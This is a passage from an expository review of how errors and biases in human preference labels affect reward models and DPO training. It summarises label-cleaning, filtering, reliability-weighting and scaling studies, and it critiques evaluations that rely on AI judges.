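*Elephant in the Room* also tested whether correcting labels improves training. The researchers asked GPT-4 four times to choose the better response in each pair. They kept the original label if GPT-4 agreed with it at least three times, and reversed it if GPT-4 disagreed at least three times. They removed pairs on which GPT-4 was evenly split, pairs whose preferred response was toxic, and pairs with identical or empty responses.

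| Data | Labels kept | Labels reversed | Pairs removed | Share of retained labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 51,714 | 20,938 | 3,604 | 71% |
| Helpfulness test set | 1,706 | 539 | 96 | 76% |
| Harmlessness test set | 799 | 485 | 1,023 | 62% |

GPT-4 reversed 27% of about 76,000 training labels. Many of these reversals may reflect different instructions rather than mistakes by the crowdworkers. The prompt told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while Anthropic's workers had judged each set of pairs by one criterion. If a worker marked a bare refusal as less harmful and GPT-4 preferred a more useful answer, both may have followed their instructions. The prompt also always listed the originally preferred response first, so any tendency by GPT-4 to favour the first response would have made the original labels look better than they were.

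The researchers then trained two language models with DPO on the original and cleaned data. They scored the results with the reward model Starling-34B, where higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Model | Training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Original | −10.3 | −10.0 | −10.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Cleaned | −9.5 | −9.7 | −9.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Original | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
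| LLaMA-7B | Cleaned | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |

Cleaning raised every score, but GPT-4 did the cleaning and another AI model, Starling, did the scoring. Starling belongs to a family of models trained on AI feedback, so it may share some of GPT-4's biases. If both score a certain style highly, training on GPT-4's choices will raise Starling's scores whether or not people like the result. The researchers checked that Starling's scores roughly followed human scores, but used assistants trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The postgraduates did not judge the DPO models in the table, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice the improvement.

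### A committee of eight reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used a stricter test for wrong labels. They compared the human labels on Anthropic's pairs with scores from eight highly rated reward models. None of the eight matched the human label on 7% of pairs, and only one to three matched it on another 19%. Three or fewer matched it on 39% of harmlessness pairs and 21% of helpfulness pairs.

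To find out why, three people reviewed 160 pairs and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability and calculated how common each was in three groups of problem pairs.

| Source | All eight models and most reviewers opposed the label | Both responses were bad | Reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
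| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Labelling mistakes are common in the first group partly because the researchers included only labels that both the models and most of the reviewers had rejected. Where the reviewers disagreed, only 2% of cases came from a mistake. This fits the earlier evidence that more careful work would settle only some disagreements.

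Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight models opposed and removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three agreed with the label. They kept other disputed pairs to preserve a range of opinion. They then used DPO to train one Llama-3-8B model on the revised data and another on the original data. GPT-4o rated the first model at least as good as the second on 77% of 100 prompts. That figure includes ties and, with 100 prompts, has a margin of error of about eight points. Three other training methods gave figures of 71 to 73%.

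Yeh and colleagues reversed about 7% of the labels in a dataset where the other cleaning project, using GPT-4, had reversed 27%, yet both projects reported better models. A higher score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that any particular reversal was correct.

### Keeping only the clear pairs

Some researchers drop doubtful pairs instead of correcting them. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps, which also made the gaps more similar in size. They reason that a single label misrepresents a pair on which people split 55 to 45, because it treats a slight preference as a certain one. Measuring such a split to within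 10 points would take almost 100 labels, which is far too expensive for a whole dataset.

For 512 prompts, GPT-4 compared the resulting assistants' responses with the preferred responses in Anthropic's data. The table gives win rates and, in brackets, the share of pairs used.

| Assistant | All pairs | Best random selection | Best selection of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
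| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Assistants trained on the clear pairs beat those trained on the full dataset by 5 to 11 points. These figures exaggerate the gain because they are the best results from several settings. For Mistral, even training on a random selection of pairs beat training on the full dataset by 4.5 points, although random selection can't improve the labels. The evaluation is also partly circular, because GPT-4 judged the assistants and had agreed with 83% of the human labels on the clearest fifth of pairs. Choosing those pairs therefore gives more weight to labels that match GPT-4's preferences.

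Gao and colleagues tried a similar filter on their simulated errors. It helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. When errors were spread evenly, the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels and the filter didn't help. Their filter used the same reward model that had supplied the right answers, an advantage that developers don't have.

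If these results hold, a developer who pays the same for every pair spends much of the budget on labels that add little. But dropping close pairs leaves the reward model with few training examples on which people disagree. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is why performance usually fell when they kept less than half of the data.

### Estimating reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep every pair but give less weight to labels that are probably wrong. Their method applies the idea behind the Dawid-Skene method to training, with the language model's own predictions taking the place of other labellers' votes. The probability that a label is correct is

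w = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the labeller's choice, and c is the estimated share of that labeller's choices that are correct. Suppose p is 20%. If the labeller is right 90% of the time, w is 69%, so training still pushes the model mostly towards the labeller's choice. If the labeller is right only 60% of the time, w is 27%, and training pushes the model mostly towards the other response. The method then moves c for each labeller towards the average w of their labels and repeats.

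The most relevant test used MultiPref, which has training data from 227 identified labellers. The researchers measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with reference answers and adjusts for length. RE-PO raised the win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.8% to 31.8% and that of a Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%.

The largest gain in win rate Cao and colleagues report, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from a dataset that doesn't identify labellers, so the method treated all the labels as one person's work. That gain also depended on assuming at the start that 90% of labels were correct. Starting values of 55%, 75% and 99% gave win rates of about 31%. Real labellers' reliability is unknown, so a developer would have to find a good starting value by trial and error.

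RE-PO could save money by reducing the effect of careless work after the labels have been bought. But, like the Dawid-Skene method, it could also discount a careful labeller with minority views. AlpacaEval 2 mainly tests whether answers are useful, so the results don't show how RE-PO affects harmlessness.

Other methods adjust the training formula without estimating each person's reliability. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models how the chance of a reversed label depends on the pair of responses, and finds that its method loses less accuracy than ordinary DPO as errors increase. These methods work best when the errors follow the pattern the researchers assumed.

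### Random errors and consistent bias

More data can make up for some random labelling errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the right answers and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used the smaller models to pick the best response from as many as 8,192. When 33.6% of the labels were wrong, the quality of the selected responses still improved roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

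This growth is slow. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,300 brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need larger datasets before the errors average out, but they don't calculate how many extra labels would offset a given error rate.

Extra data does not remove a bias that labellers share. Suppose careful people prefer a short, accurate response to a long, flawed one by 60 to 40. In one project, labellers guess at random on 30% of pairs, so the short response gets 57% of the labels. In another, they pick the longer response on 30% of pairs without reading, so the short one gets 42%. The table shows the chance that the short response gets most of the labels.

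| Number of labels | Labellers guess on 30% | Labellers pick the longer response on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 11 | 68% | 29% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A reward model would learn the same thing from single labels on many similar pairs. In the second project, more data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Estimating reliability could make this worse, since RE-PO would give more weight to the labellers who shared the bias and less to those who had read the responses. This risk is realistic because Wu and Aji's crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers with major errors to short correct ones.

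Some training methods may limit the damage from labelling errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length, so that shorter responses were marked as better too often, and reports that its method chose the right response more often than other robust methods. Some consistent errors also do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, systematic shifts in the graded labels hardly affected accuracy, perhaps because a labeller who exaggerates every preference still prefers the same response.

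The harm from real biases is harder to measure because researchers would need a standard free of them. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering out inconsistent labellers flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the effect of those changes on a trained model remains untested.

### Training on labels from different sources

None of these training experiments compared labels produced at different levels of pay, expertise or time per judgement. Published experiments that do so with preference data are hard to find, if any exist. Researchers can simulate labelling errors at a chosen rate for almost no cost, but a real comparison would require them to pay for the same data to be labelled several times. Liu and colleagues describe the exact relationship between label quality and model performance as unclear.

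The closest comparison is *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024), which trained the same language model on labels from experts, two labelling companies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The task was to find the uses that reviewers mentioned for a product. The models trained on the companies' labels did significantly worse than the others. The companies' workers had found uses in 24% and 18% of reviews, compared with about 30% for the experts, and the models trained on their labels reproduced this error by predicting too few uses. Finding what a review mentions has a clearer right answer than choosing between two responses, so expertise might affect preference data less, or differently.

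Correcting the answers used for training had a large effect in one experiment on medical calculations. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, one on a benchmark's original answers and the other on recomputed answers. The first matched physicians' answers 38.4% of the time and the second 51.9%. The test had only 50 items, so the gap might be quite different on another set. The result is most relevant to preference pairs that depend on a medical fact, where a wrong label rewards a wrong answer.

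Expertise may also matter more as models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already judge better than non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best labels can improve them further. If so, experiments on small, older models could underestimate the value of expert labels today.

In a direct experiment, researchers would give several groups of labellers the same pairs under different conditions, train a model on each group's labels, and have people compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers would need about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two models. They would also need to train each model several times, because two training runs on identical labels can produce different models.
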